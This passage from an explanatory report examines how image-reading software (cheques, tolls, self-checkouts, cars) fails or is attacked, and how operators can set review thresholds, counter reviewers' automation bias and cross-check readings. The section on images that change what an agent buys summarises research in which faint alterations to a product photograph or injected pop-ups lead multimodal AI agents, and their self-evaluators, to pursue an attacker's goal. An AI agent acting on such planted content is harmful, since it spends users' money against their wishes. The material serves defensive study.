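This was another white-box attack, although the researchers did not need to know the questions in advance. The altered watermarks could also mislead related models that the researchers had not used to prepare them. An operator whose system builds on an openly published model should therefore assume that an attacker can practise on a similar model.

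The attack could help someone get a document past automatic screening, but only if the operator lets through documents that the software can't read. If the operator holds them for a person to check, the attacker gains only a delay. A supplier could not use the attack to raise the total on an invoice, because it did not steer the models towards a chosen answer.

### Images that change what an agent buys

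An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching a shop's website, comparing products and placing an order. Pintore and colleagues cite the Agents Payments Protocol, a standard that lets such agents start financial transactions, and warn that a doctored invoice could lead an agent to authorise an unwanted payment. They did not test an agent that makes payments, but other researchers have tested agents on websites built to imitate real kinds of sites.

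Wu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, used VisualWebArena, a test environment with working imitations of an online shop and a classified ads site. They wrote 200 tasks in which a user makes an ordinary request and an attacker wants the agent to do something else. The attacker could change a single image, such as a product photograph, that took up less than 5% of the page. The changes were too faint for a person to notice.

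The agents followed the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases, even though they relied on commercial models whose internal settings the researchers could not see. Giving an agent more ways to check its own work did not reliably help. Some agents used a second component to evaluate their progress, and when the attacker misled that component too, the attack's success rate rose by a relative 15% to 20%.

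Cruder methods than hidden pixel changes also work on agents, as they do on banks. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-up boxes to the screens of agents that browse websites and operate computers. A person would probably recognise and ignore the boxes, but the agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made little difference.

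A dishonest seller would be better placed than a cheque thief on the five questions. The seller controls the product photograph, can see from the sales figures whether a change has worked, and can reach every agent that visits the page. Suppose 1,000 agents a day look at a product on which the seller earns $10. If an altered photograph raised the share that buy it from 2% to 10%, the seller would earn an extra $800 a day from one image. Most of these errors would be silent, because each buyer would receive a real product and might never suspect anything.

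That sum assumes that one photograph works on agents with different models and instructions. The 67% is the highest rate that Wu and colleagues report, and it is for agents they targeted. A seller who doesn't know which agents will visit should expect a lower rate.

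## Choosing which readings a person must check

Many of the errors described so far would have done little harm if someone had looked at the image before the operator acted on the label. Checking takes time and money, so an operator with millions of readings has to decide which to send to a reviewer. It also has to find out whether its reviewers notice the errors.

### Comparing the cost of a review with the cost of an error

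Engineers studied this choice long before neural networks read number plates. Chow (1957) treated machine reading of characters as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to choose a label. Chow published a general rule for rejection in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it. An operator can derive the rule by comparing two costs.

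Let *q* be the chance that a reading is wrong, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong reading and *R* the cost of a review. If the system acts automatically, the expected cost is *q* × *C*. If a person checks the reading and always gets it right, the cost is *R*. A review is therefore worthwhile when

*q* × *C* > *R*, or *q* > *R* / *C*

Suppose a review costs $0.30 and an error costs $15. The operator should review every reading with a chance of error above 0.30 / 15, or 2%. At a 5% chance of error, accepting the reading without review would cost $0.75 on average, so the review saves $0.45. At a 1% chance, it would cost $0.15 on average, so the review would lose $0.15.

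If the confidence score is calibrated, the chance of error is one minus the score, so the threshold in this example is 98%. The same calculation can show what error cost a given threshold suits. With a threshold of 94%, E-470 accepts readings with up to a 6% chance of error, which makes sense if an error costs about 17 times as much as a review (1 / 0.06). With reviews at $0.30, that is $5 per error. The hypothetical toll road in the section on measurement lost an average of $7.40 per error, so it should set its threshold at about 96%.

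These thresholds will be wrong if the scores are inaccurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of label. A toll road could set a higher threshold for plates with an O, a Q or a zero than for plates without easily confused characters. The toll road doesn't need accurate scores everywhere, because all that matters is whether a reading is above or below the threshold. With a 98% threshold, it doesn't matter whether a reading's true chance of being right is 99% or 99.9%.

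Operators also can't rely on low scores to flag every difficult image. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input: ambiguity and novelty. A blurred character that could be an O or a Q is ambiguous, and the software may divide its confidence between the two. A new plate design is novel, and the software may misread it with full confidence. Operators should therefore send new designs to reviewers whatever the score, until an audit shows that the software can read them.

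### Larger sums need higher thresholds

Chow's rule also works when the costs differ from one reading to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of a rejection as *c*(*x*), where *x* is the individual input, and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*(*x*). In this notation an error always costs 1, so *c*(*x*) is the same ratio as *R* / *C*. When an error costs more and a review costs the same, the ratio falls and the threshold rises:

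| Cost of an error | Review if the chance of error is above | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6% | 94% |
| $15 | 2% | 98% |
| $300 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| $30,000 | 0.001% | 99.999% |

An attacker would gain $300 from the $401 cheque that the software read as $701, and $30,000 if the software made the same mistake, reading a 4 as a 7, on a cheque for $40,100. If a bank used a 94% threshold for both, it could accept a reading of the larger cheque with a 6% chance of error. It would then be risking an average loss of $1,800 to save $0.30 on a review.

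No ordinary audit can confirm that readings with a score of 99.999% are really that accurate. By the earlier formula, that would take about 300,000 readings with no errors. A bank that has checked 3,000 readings and found no errors can be confident only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. To be safe, it should have a person check the reading of any cheque where an error could cost more than $0.30 / 0.001, or $300.

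If there are too few reviewers to check everything the rule selects, they should start with the readings that have the largest expected losses, which may not be the ones with the lowest scores. A $4 toll with a score of 90% has an expected loss of $0.40. A cheque with a score of 99% and a possible loss of $1,000 has an expected loss of $10, so it should come first.

When deciding whether a person should review a reading, operators should count the harm from delay as well as the expense of the review. A toll bill can be held for a week, but a car's emergency braking has to act before anyone could check the reading. A mistaken arrest does so much harm, and a few hours of checking are usually such a small burden, that the rule calls for a review every time.

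### What conformal risk control guarantees

An operator can also set a threshold without assuming the confidence scores are calibrated. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method that uses a sample of readings with known answers to keep the average loss below a chosen limit.

Suppose a toll road wants no more than one in 1,000 of all its readings to cause an automatic wrong bill. It draws a random sample of 2,999 past readings and has staff label them. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong readings above that threshold, adds one as a safety margin, and divides by 3,000, the sample size plus one. It then chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the result at or below 0.1%. Since (2 + 1) / 3,000 is exactly 0.1%, at most two wrong readings in the sample can be above the chosen threshold.

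The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next reading will not exceed the limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this is an average over both the random choice of the sample and the next reading, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. The guarantee also doesn't cover each driver separately, so it would not have protected Jilian Parker, whose plate the system repeatedly confused with the same other plate.

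The method requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss. The number of wrong automatic bills meets this condition, because a higher threshold can only remove bills from the automatic group. But the percentage of automatic bills that are wrong can rise. If two of 1,000 automatic bills are wrong, the rate is 0.2%. If a higher threshold then removes 500 correct bills and leaves both wrong ones, the rate doubles to 0.4%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition the loss can go far above the limit, so an operator has to choose carefully which number to control.

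Future readings must also be exchangeable with the sample, meaning that they all could have come in any order, like random draws from the same traffic. This assumption fails when a new plate design appears or when an attacker deliberately submits images unlike any in the sample.

A bank can protect itself partly by sending some readings to a person at random, whatever their score. If it reviews 3% of all cheques this way, there is a 95% chance that a person will check at least one of a thief's 100 deposits. A person would still read both the digits and the words on an altered $401 cheque as $401. At $0.30 a review, the random checks would cost the bank less than a cent per cheque processed.

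### New York's bus cameras

These calculations assume that the reviewer catches every error. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of errors, a review saves *d* × *q* × *C*, and the break-even chance of error rises to *R* / (*d* × *C*). If reviewers miss half the errors, the 2% in the first example becomes 4%, so the operator would review fewer readings. A mass ticketing error in New York suggests that *d* can be low even when a person officially reviews everything.

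Buses in New York carry cameras that use software from the start-up Hayden AI to detect vehicles blocking bus lanes. In 2024, the system mistakenly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes, the M79 and the Bx35, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of these vehicles were legally parked. The other tickets were issued during what should have been a 60-day warning period, when drivers who blocked the lane were not supposed to be fined.

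The bus lane on the M79 route breaks in places for legal parking, but the cameras' programming did not account for these spaces. George Han received three tickets in one day and about a dozen in all. Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, reports that Han tried to fight them in court, with little success, and that a flurry of apology letters followed after he went to a local television station. According to Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras*, a first ticket costs $50 and each later one $250, so the 3,800 tickets came to at least $190,000. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the buses, said it had reversed all of them and was refunding anyone who had paid.

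Hayden AI's chief growth officer told Rose that the problem "had nothing to do with the AI". In one sense he was right, because the cameras correctly detected parked cars and the mistakes were in the map of the kerb and the date when fines began. More accurate recognition would not have prevented any of these tickets, but a competent review could have.

New York's transportation department says that a person reviews every violation its automated cameras report. It declined to explain how the reviewers had missed that hundreds of the cars were legally parked. In at least one case, the photograph printed on the ticket was enough to reveal the mistake. It showed Johnatan Cuji's car in a legal parking zone, short of the line where the bus lane began.

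The remaining tickets, about 2,900 or 77% of the total, are weaker evidence of careless reviewing, because a photograph of a car in a bus lane looks the same during the warning period as after it. A reviewer whose only task was to decide whether the car blocked the lane could have judged every picture correctly and still approved tickets that should not have been sent. To catch the error, the reviewer needed to know when fines began on that route. A simple date check in the software would have caught it more cheaply than a person. The warning period was also meant to reveal faults like the one in the map before anyone had to pay, but the wrong date removed that protection.

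The same kind of error occurred in California, where the Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District sent $110 tickets to drivers who had parked legally, away from a bus stop. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions* (2026) notes that this agency also claimed staff were reviewing the cases.

### How much time each reviewer has

New York's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras report more than 40,000 violations a day. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts without a break. The city declined to say how many people review them. If there were only ten, each would have about seven seconds per violation. Thirty seconds may be too little for a bus-lane case, since the reviewer is supposed to watch a video and may have to work out which parking rules apply there.

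If a reviewer costs $36 an hour, a 30-second review costs $0.30, and reviewing all 40,000 violations would cost $12,000 a day. That is probably good value. If a wrong ticket does at least $50 of damage, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.6%. But this is true only if the city hires enough reviewers to spend 30 seconds on each violation.

New York has kept human review as the programme has grown. The system sends the video, images, plate, location and time of each violation to city employees, according to an MTA announcement about new routes in May 2026. San Francisco will soon face the same staffing question, as its transport agency has approved a $55 million bus camera system that should help it process up to five times as many citations (Maxwell, 2026, *SFMTA Approves $55 Million AI Camera System*). If the number of reviewers stayed the same, a fivefold increase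 in citations would cut the time for each case from 30 seconds to six.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. Each case came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

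The effect is much smaller in some studies in which people give their own answer before they see the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers looked at whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts crossed that line to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38, which is about 7% of all assessments. The 7% understates how often wrong advice persuaded the experts, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

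*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar order with one group from the US military academy at West Point and another from the general public. People identified something themselves, then received advice that sometimes contradicted them. They switched to a wrong answer at rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, so an operator can't assume the software is wrong whenever a reviewer disagrees with it.

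These experiments used different tasks, so they don't prove that answering first explains the difference between 7% and the radiologists' much larger drop. Rating a mammogram is harder than reading a clear number plate. Reviewers of toll images probably defer to the software less when the picture is sharp and more when it is blurred, which is when the software is most likely to need correcting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many review screens could discourage corrections by accident, for example by letting reviewers approve a ticket with one click but requiring a typed explanation to reject it.

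*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, counted four studies that found no automation bias, alongside nine that did. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias among experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice properly. Ticket reviewers are doing their real job, but the work is repetitive and somebody else bears the consequences of their mistakes, so an operator should not expect them to behave like the experts.

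### How often reviewers reject the machine's flags

Reviewers don't always defer to the software. In Queensland's phone and seatbelt programme, the vendor's staff rejected about 95% of the software's flags in 2024. The state's revenue office then issued no fine in about 17% of the cases the staff had approved, according to figures from the Queensland Audit Office. Some of those decisions may have been made for reasons unrelated to the picture, but they suggest that a second review by a different organisation can change the result.

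A high rejection rate does not show how many wrong flags reviewers still approve. A low rate is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers are not checking. Complaints reveal some of the errors that reviewers missed. Western Australia issued nearly 54,000 seatbelt notices between October 2025 and April 2026, after staff had checked the images. According to *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan* (Lam Giang, 2026), a Vietnamese report based on Australian newspapers, about 3,400 people asked for a review, and the state cancelled more than 2,000 notices.

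Officials said this was less than 4% of all notices and took it as a sign that most people accepted they had done wrong. But more than 60% of the people who complained succeeded. If 5% of the roughly 50,600 unchallenged notices would also have been cancelled on review, they would add about 2,500 wrong fines, more than the state cancelled. Many disputed cases involved passengers, often children, who wore the belt under an arm or behind their back. The camera may have labelled some of these correctly, and staff may have cancelled the fine because the driver could not reasonably have prevented the offence.

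Adelaide's figures have the same limits. The city used camera cars to issue 31,373 parking fines in 2024–25, each after an officer had looked at the photographs. It received 2,199 requests for review and withdrew 563 fines, according to techAU's *SA wants tickets on windscreens, not AI parking fines in the mail* (2026). That is about 26% of the challenges and 1.8% of the fines. HeadTopics' *Adelaide Council Parking Fines Withdrawn At High Rate Amid Oversight Concerns*, which relays a newspaper report, says the city withdraws some fines out of leniency, for example after a medical emergency. It also quotes an academic who warns that large numbers of automated flags can lead reviewers to approve them without proper checks. The city's figures don't show whether this has happened in Adelaide.

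Victoria's auditor-general examined a similar phone and seatbelt programme in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (VAGO, 2026). The report concludes that the process of verifying images and issuing fines, which includes several stages of human review, works as intended. However, the responsible department relies on the contractor's own data for some of its performance measures and does not verify them. An operator has to test its reviewers itself to know whether they catch errors.

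### Making review more reliable

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to hide the machine's answer from the reviewer, as in an audit. The reviewer types the plate number or the amount on the cheque, and the software compares this with its own answer. This takes a few seconds longer than clicking "approve". If the answers differ, a second person should decide between them without knowing which came from the machine. Showing the first reviewer the machine's answer and asking them to reconsider could make things worse. When the pathology experts changed their minds after seeing the machine's answer, slightly more than half of the changes were for the worse.

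Hiding the software's answer from reviewers is harder when the software flags offences. Reviewers know that every picture they see was flagged, and this alone suggests that it shows an offence. The operator can mix in pictures that the software did not flag. Doing so also helps the operator estimate how many offences the software misses, but the extra pictures take up reviewers' time.

Another option is to have two people read each image separately. If each misses 10% of the errors and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the errors will get past both. The gain is smaller in practice because the same blurred character can mislead both readers. Two reviewers in New York with the same incorrect map would probably have approved the same tickets. The second reader also needs to work without seeing the first one's decision, which would otherwise act as a suggestion.

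Operators can use Chow's rule to decide when a second review is worth paying for. Suppose a reading has a 10% chance of error and the first reviewer catches 90% of errors, leaving a 1% chance, and that a second review costs $0.30. If an error costs $15, the remaining expected loss is $0.15, which is less than the price of the review. If an error costs $300, the remaining expected loss is $3, and a second review that catches 90% of the remaining errors would save $2.70, which is more than its price.

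Neither method measures how many errors reviewers miss. The operator can measure this by planting cases that have a known wrong label but look like ordinary work. If reviewers approve 30 of 200 planted errors, they miss about 15%, give or take five percentage points. The operator can then use 0.85 for *d* in the formula instead of assuming that review is perfect. The planted cases should include errors in applying the rule as well as errors in the label, such as a legally parked car or a ticket dated during a warning period. The operator must also prevent any planted cases that reviewers approve from becoming real bills.

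Planted errors can improve reviewers' work as well as measure it. When only one reading in 500 is wrong, reviewers may approve hundreds in a row and stop expecting a mistake. Planting one error in every 50 readings, and promptly telling reviewers which ones they missed, gives them a reason to keep looking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of how a system performs as a possible way to reduce automation bias, and this feedback would help create them. Planting errors works badly if managers also judge reviewers by how many cases they finish, because the fastest way to finish more cases is to approve everything.

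Finally, reviewers need the authority to stop the action. In Baltimore County, they correctly cancelled the gun alert, but a principal who had not seen the cancellation could still set off a police response. The operator should require a reviewer's approval before any action, except where the delay would be more dangerous than a false alarm. Reviewers should also be able to pause a whole group of cases. If a reviewer who rejects a ticket for a legally parked car on East 79th Street can also pause every ticket from the same stretch of kerb until someone checks the map, they may help hundreds of drivers instead of one.

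## Checking a reading against independent evidence

A human reviewer usually sees the same picture as the software, so a smudged digit can mislead both. An independent check compares the reading with other evidence about the same item. A computer can make this comparison, so the operator can check every item and send reviewers only the ones where the sources disagree.

### The two amounts on a cheque

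A cheque gives the amount in figures and again in words, so each can be used to check the other. Global Bank's *About CAR/LAR*, a help page for cheque-scanning software, describes how the program compares the two amounts. If a smudge makes the 4 in $401 look like a 7, the words "four hundred and one" will expose the error.

When the two amounts on a cheque really do differ, the words prevail over the figures under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind US states' rules on cheques. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-114* and the Iowa Code's *Contradictory terms of instrument* (2026) word this rule identically. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, applies it to a customer's complaint in *I wrote a check for $89 but incorrectly wrote out the amount*. The customer had written out "eight-hundred and ninety dollars", so the bank was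 right to pay $890.

Burnett and Al-Abed point out in *Written Amount Required on Check?* that most cheque-reading equipment nevertheless reads the figures. A machine that read only the figures on the $89 cheque could get every digit right and still cause the wrong payment. According to BankersOnline's *POA*, whoever encodes a cheque's amount bears the risk of an encoding error, which gives banks a reason to read both the words and the figures. US Treasury cheques don't allow this comparison because they state the amount only in figures.

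### The typed amount and the magnetic line

A customer who deposits a cheque by phone may also type the amount. EECU, a credit union, warns that it may reject a cheque if the typed amount doesn't match the cheque. This can catch an accidental misreading, because the customer has the paper in hand. But Republic Bank's app fills in the amount from the photograph and lets the customer edit it. A customer who accepts that figure without comparing it to the cheque adds no new evidence. The bank could keep the customer's figure independent by asking for it before showing the app's reading.

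Customers also mistype amounts, and according to Westpac's *I entered the incorrect amount of the cheque when I scanned it*, overnight processing will correct the deposit. The typed amount offers no protection against a dishonest depositor, who will type $701 to match a picture altered to be read as $701.

The line of numbers at the bottom of a cheque identifies the bank and the account. A bank's scanner can read its magnetic ink and also photograph it, so the two readings can be compared. Digital Check's *MICR / OCR Mismatch* shows a money order on which one method read a 2 and the other a 5, which would prompt the operator to rescan it or type the number. Digital Check, which makes such scanners, says magnetic reading is over 99.9% accurate under normal conditions and the odds of both methods producing the same wrong digit are "virtually zero". It gives no data for either claim, but the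 methods do fail for different reasons, since weak magnetic ink can still look black to a camera.

A phone can't read the magnetic ink on a check, so a phone deposit relies on the photograph alone. A scanner that reads the ink helps identify the right account but doesn't confirm the handwritten amount.

### What a second reader is worth

Suppose two readers each get 1% of cheques wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong amount one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the share of cheques that pass with a wrong amount is:

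0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

A single reader would misread 1,000 of those 100,000 cheques. If two readers processed every cheque, both would misread 10 of them and give the same wrong amount for one of those 10.

The calculation is correct only if the second reader's error rate is still 1% on the cheques that the first one misreads. Bad handwriting can make both misread the same cheque. If the second reader gets 30% of those cheques wrong, the number that pass with a wrong amount rises from 1 to 30 in 100,000.

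If an attacker alters both amounts to match, the two readings are no longer independent. In the cheque study, Balkanski and colleagues succeeded on 17.1% of the cheques they attacked, about 17,000 times the rate calculated by multiplying the two ordinary error rates. That calculation therefore can't be used to estimate how often an attack will succeed. The 17.1% applies only to altered cheques, so it doesn't predict a bank's overall error rate.

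Comparing the two readings still made the attack harder. Among the high-confidence successes, misleading both the words reader and the figures reader took, on average, more than six times as many queries as misleading the figures reader alone. When the same researchers attacked Tesseract, which reads each word only once, changing a single pixel made it misread about half of 100 printed words as other English words. The cheques needed about 27 changed pixels. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but every extra query an attacker needs helps a bank that limits attempts.

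### Readers that make the same mistakes

Comparing a cheque's amount in figures with its amount in words can miss discrepancies if one model reads both. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, tested this at the US bank BNY with two general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On 124 cheques whose two amounts differed, GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for 9.7% and Claude for 4.0%. A program that compared the outputs would not have flagged these cheques. When the researchers blacked out the figures and asked for them anyway, the share of matching amounts rose to 71.0% for GPT-4.1 and 52.4% for Claude. The models may have inferred the figures from the words, although a match alone doesn't prove it.

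Confidence scores were not a reliable sign of error. In a larger set of 243 cheques, GPT-4.1's confidence averaged about 95 out of 100 when it wrongly gave the same amount in figures and words, compared with 84 for figures and 75 for words across all the cheques. For almost half of these cheques, the dataset recorded only one of the two amounts, and the researchers counted the other as zero.

Cropping the cheque image sometimes helped. When the models read the figures from a crop and the words from the full image, matching outputs in the larger set fell from 5.3% to 0.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 5.8% to 1.6% for Claude. When they read the words from a crop and the figures from the full image, the rates rose to about 16% and 15%. Cropping both barely changed Claude's rate. A bank therefore has to test its own setup on cheques known to contain a mismatch.

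Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often if they shared a developer or architecture, or if they were more accurate. These tests used text, and a multiple-choice question has far fewer wrong answers than a cheque has wrong amounts. Still, an operator should measure how often its two readers agree on a wrong amount before assuming they do so one time in ten.

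### Ranking the checks

The more separate a second source is from the first, the harder it is for one cause to mislead both. This table starts with the weakest kind of check:

| Second source | Cheque | Toll | Self-checkout | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, same model family | One model reads figures and words | Another version of the same plate reader | Another version of the same product classifier | Two similar networks on one camera |
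| Same image, different method | Separate readers for figures and words | Software that recognises the car's make and colour | Software that reads text on the packaging | Software that tracks movement without naming the object |
| Different sensor | Magnetic reading of the account line | Transponder | Scale or barcode scanner | Radar or lidar |
| Record outside the attacker's control | The payer's list of cheques | Vehicle register | The shop's record of product weights | Map |

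An attacker who controls an image can alter everything in it, no matter how many programs read it. The attacker would need a different physical trick to mislead another sensor, and tampering with the item does not change a record kept elsewhere.

For cheques, that record can be a list that a business sends its bank of the cheques it has written. If a cheque is listed at $401, the bank can question a payment of $701 no matter how the attacker misled the software. The comparison also catches cheques that a thief has chemically altered. But this helps only if the bank acts on the mismatch. U.S. Bank's *Mobile SinglePoint Demo* shows business customers a sample cheque for $689,221.01 marked "Amount Mismatch", with "Pay" as the default decision. If a bank applied that default whenever a customer failed to respond, it would pay those cheques despite the mismatch.

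At a self-checkout, a scale can confirm a packaged product whose weight the shop has on record, but not loose fruit. A barcode scanner works independently of the camera, but a shopper can defeat it by attaching a cheaper product's barcode.

### Make and colour at the toll

A toll road can compare the vehicle in the photograph with the one registered under the plate number. The same check would have spared the Auckland driver BP's letters about a black station wagon. Lima, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition*, measured how well software can describe the vehicle, using images from police cameras in Brazil. Their best plate reader got 98.0% of plates right, though the collection left out the least legible ones. When it misread a plate, separate software still identified the make correctly 85.7% of the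 time, and got the colour, make, model and type all right 68.4% of the time.

The errors were not fully independent. The software got the make wrong in 5.4% of cases when the plate was read correctly and in 14.3% when it was misread. Infrared images, mostly taken at night, made up about a fifth of the collection but accounted for 46.2% of the misread plates. They also lack colour, so the vehicle's colour can't be used to check the reading in the images where misreadings are most common.

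Lima and colleagues could not measure how often a misread number belongs to a similar car, because that requires the full vehicle register. Suppose that in 15% of misreadings, the number belongs to a car of the same make as the software reports. Out of 100,000 readings, 2,000 would be wrong, and comparing makes would flag 1,700 of them, along with about 5,300 correct readings. At $0.30 each, the reviews would cost $2,100, or about $1.20 for each misreading caught. The hypothetical toll road loses an average of $7.40 per error, so the reviews would be good value.

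Comparing all four attributes would flag 18.9% of the correct readings, or about 18,500. If it reduced chance matches from 15% to 1%, it would catch 280 more misreadings, but the additional reviews would cost over $14 for each one caught. The toll road should compare only the make, while police deciding whether to stop a driver at gunpoint should compare everything they can.

A thief can defeat this check by copying the plate of a car of the same model and colour. A transponder provides separate evidence if its account lists a different plate, but a thief can drive without one.

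### Attacks on several vehicle sensors

Cars that combine cameras with radar or lidar can check one sensor against another, but this protects them from attack only if nobody can mislead every sensor at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged that assumption. A sticker changes what a camera records but not the shape that lidar measures, so the researchers changed the shape of objects such as traffic cones, which affects both sensors. They tested three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes, on software from two open-source driving systems. The attack hid the objects more than 90% of the time. In simulation, a car running one of these systems, Baidu's Apollo, hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

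This attack was white-box, meaning the attacker knew the inner workings of the recognition system, and the physical evidence for it is limited. In a miniature set-up, a 3D-printed object evaded both the camera and the lidar in 85–90% of 20 positions. The experiments don't show how well the attack would work on the proprietary software in commercial driverless taxis.

A third sensor doesn't rule out this kind of attack. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) attacked lidar, camera and radar together. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* quotes their finding that two small objects could continuously hide a vehicle from a real test car.

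An attacker can sometimes defeat a system that combines camera and lidar data by deceiving only the lidar. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes false lidar signals that do this by staying consistent with the camera's data. Attackers could also use coordinated false camera and lidar signals to make a car detect something that isn't there. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports an 85.5% success rate for this kind of attack, but only in simulation.

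Many cars also merge their sensors' data into one estimate instead of comparing separate conclusions. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five systems that merge camera and radar data. Blurring or distorting the camera image severely reduced performance, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar reduced performance much less, which the researchers think is mainly because the systems depend strongly on the camera. They recommend checking whether the sensors agree and relying less on one that appears unreliable.

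The Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber had disabled before the Tempe crash, was closer to an independent check because it had its own radar and did not depend on how Uber's software labeled objects. A map stored in the car can also help, because covering a stop sign doesn't remove it from the map. But a map doesn't show pedestrians and goes out of date when the road changes.

### The cost of disagreements

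In the cheque calculation, the second reader prevents 999 errors but creates 1,989 disagreements for people to settle. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes almost 17 hours. At $0.30 a review, the total cost is about $600, or $0.60 for each error prevented.

Anyone can deliberately add to this work by writing cheques with different amounts in figures and words, and 2,000 such cheques would double the number of reviews. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models human review as a queue that people can clear only at a limited rate. In such a queue, the extra cases would delay honest customers. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that alter inputs to control who handles them, for example to send more paid work to an accomplice.

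A backlog becomes dangerous if the operator clears it by accepting items that have waited too long. An attacker could then flood the queue and wait for one valuable cheque to pass unchecked. The operator should hold mismatched items until someone resolves them, and can put customers with many mismatches in a separate queue so that they mostly delay each other.

EECU lets customers click "continue" when its app can't read a cheque properly, then reviews every deposit, typically within one business day. This spares honest customers a delay, but it also lets through deposits from dishonest ones, so the review prevents a loss only if it happens before the customer can withdraw the money.

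If a car's camera detects an obstacle and its radar doesn't, the car has to brake or keep going within seconds, so it can't queue the disagreement for later review. If it always brakes, an attacker who can create false obstacles could make it brake repeatedly. When there is enough distance, the car can slow down gently while it takes more readings.

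## Testing the system under attack and hardening the classifier

Comparing sensors and records makes an attack harder, but to find out how much harder, an operator needs someone to attack the system. The cheapest test feeds altered image files straight to the classifier, the network that assigns the label. This can overstate the risk, because later software may catch the classifier's error. It can also understate the risk, because it leaves out attacks that exploit the camera or the rules that act on the label. Research on road signs, which began with classifiers the researchers had built and later moved to cars on sale, illustrates both problems.

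### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45". The stickers looked like graffiti, which most drivers ignore. The attack worked on every picture taken in a lab setting and on 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. On a second classifier, it worked on 87.5% of the frames. This was a white-box attack on networks the researchers had trained themselves, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on ordinary signs.

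Eykholt and colleagues tested classifiers on pictures already cropped around the sign. A car also needs a detector to find signs in the whole scene, which their study left out, although they later extended the method to one. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the stickers did not fool the detectors of the time, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) also cites this result. The 84.8% figure therefore measured only the classifier, and it gave little reason to expect that a car would drive through a junction without stopping.

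### Cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Without access to the car's software, the researchers altered speed limit signs in ways that consistently fooled the reader in real driving. The result did not show how many other cars the attack would work on.

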